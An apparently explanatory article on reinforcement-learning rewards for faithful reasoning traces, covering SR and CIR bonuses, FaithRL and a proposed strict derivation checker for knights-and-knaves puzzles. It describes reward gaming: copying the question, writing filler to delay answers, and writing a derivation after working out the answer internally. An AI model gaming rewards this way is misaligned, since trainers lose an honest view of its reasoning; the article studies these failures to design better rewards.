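The team's other remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

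$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

A weight of 1 worked best for both bonuses. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. In three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8, final accuracy was again similar, although the outcome-only model learned faster at first. Neither bonus reliably improved accuracy on tasks the model could hardly ever solve.

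The SR bonus is expensive because it needs two queries to GPT-4o-mini for every response. The researchers therefore reduced the group size from eight attempts to four, but one pass through 20,000 problems still takes 160,000 queries, and the cost kept them from repeating the SR runs. Because of the smaller groups, the SR model and the standard outcome-only model had unequal numbers of attempts.

A model could earn the SR bonus by copying the question into its trace, because the second model would then have the question either way. So Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with a stricter version of SR that first removes paraphrases of the question. The gains remained, so the model hadn't merely learned to repeat the question.

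Both bonuses also reward wrong answers. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained trace earns as much as a right answer with an SR of 0. The CIR bonus also rewards a model for delaying its answer. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a model that wrote filler and named a guess at the end had a higher CIR than one that derived its answer.

Some of the printed traces contain errors that these measures miss. In one task, the model must find how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with the CIR bonus, it filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and gave 557 as the answer. After training with the SR bonus, it answered −1 for a string of five 1s and six 0s, although such a string can be rearranged to alternate.

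The 4×4 Sudoku examples are the most relevant to deduction. The model copied out the puzzle when trained with the CIR bonus, and with the SR bonus it restated the rules and wrote that it could deduce the missing numbers. Neither trace contains a deduction. However, average scores from a language-model judge showed more concrete steps and calculations after training with either bonus, so these examples may not be typical.

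### Filtering out lucky successes

FaithRL changes which steps of a response GRPO reinforces or penalizes. A positive advantage applies only to steps supported by the required evidence, and a negative one only to unsupported steps. An unsupported argument that happens to reach the right answer therefore gets no reinforcement, and supported steps aren't penalized for a mistake at the end.

Gui and colleagues combined this filter with a new answer reward. If the untrained model is right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, a right answer gets 0.4, a wrong one −0.6 and a refusal 0. A model that has narrowed a question down to two options would lose 0.1 on average by guessing, so refusing is better.

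On questions that require facts from several documents, FaithRL raised the share of supported steps in Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. However, FaithRL's training rewarded the same property that this share measures. The method used only 13.7% more GPU time. The filter alone lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.8%, and only combining it with the new answer reward brought accuracy back to 82.4%.

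The filter can't be used on knights and knaves puzzles without changes, because it checks which evidence a step uses, not whether the conclusion follows. In a puzzle that needs every clue, an invalid inference from a genuine clue would pass. The evidence check would have to be replaced with a solver.

*LogicPuzzleRL* rewards the layout and correctness of each step as well as the final answer, although its abstract describes simple right-or-wrong feedback. Training on all seven of its puzzle types raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.5% to 48.2%. The paper has no outcome-only run for comparison and reports no measurements of the traces, so it doesn't show that the step rewards caused the gain.

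### A trainer for three-person puzzles

A knights and knaves puzzle with three people has only eight possible assignments. If a small model were trained to write derivations for these puzzles, an outcome reward would reinforce many guesses early in training, because about 66% of groups of eight random guesses contain at least one correct answer. But the small number of assignments also lets a program check any deduction by going through all eight, without a solver.

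A sensible design, though no one has tested this exact combination, would take the formal clues from the generator and have the model write its trace as numbered records. Each record would contain a conclusion and the clues or earlier records that support it. For the puzzle about A, B and C, a complete trace could look like this:

| Record | Conclusion | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose A is a knight | None |
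| 2 | B is a knave | Record 1, A's statement |
| 3 | C is a knight | Record 1, C's statement |
| 4 | A is a knave, which ends the supposition | Records 1 to 3, B's statement |
| 5 | B is a knight | Record 4, A's statement |
| 6 | C is a knave | Record 4, C's statement |

Record 4 holds because if B were a knave, B's claim that A and C are the same type would be false, but records 1 and 3 make both of them knights. The checker tests each record only against its stated reasons, so the statement "A is a knave" fails when it comes with no reasons. The checker also has to confirm that the conclusions outside any supposition leave exactly one possible assignment of knights and knaves.

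The reward would be 1 if every record passes, the derivation is complete and the answer matches it, and 0 otherwise. Restating clues would not increase the reward. Right answers without a derivation should not get a smaller reward either, because when only one response in a group is rewarded, GRPO would reinforce a lucky guess as strongly as a derivation. Partial credit in Countdown has the same problem.

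In a group with one valid derivation, one lucky guess and six wrong answers, an outcome reward gives both right answers an advantage of +1.73. The strict reward gives the valid derivation +2.65 and the lucky guess −0.38.

The model learns nothing from a strict reward if none of its traces pass, so the trainer should first fine-tune it on correct derivations. Based on Yu and colleagues' results, 64 examples is a reasonable number to try. A program can write the derivations, as Chulin Xie et al.'s did, but it must work through every case instead of stopping at the first assignment that fits. They should include both direct deductions and proofs by contradiction. If too few traces pass after that, using easier two-person puzzles is safer than giving partial credit.

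Two limits would remain. The model could list all eight assignments and reject seven, which is valid but becomes impractical with many more people. It could also work out the answer internally and write the derivation afterwards. CIR can help detect this, but the trainer should use it only as a measurement, because rewarding it would encourage the model to delay its answer.

The trainer also needs an outcome-only run that starts from the same fine-tuned model and uses the same records and number of attempts. The trainer can then compare the share of all test puzzles for which each resulting model gives both a right answer and a complete derivation. Without the outcome-only run, the fine-tuning or the record format could account for the whole improvement.
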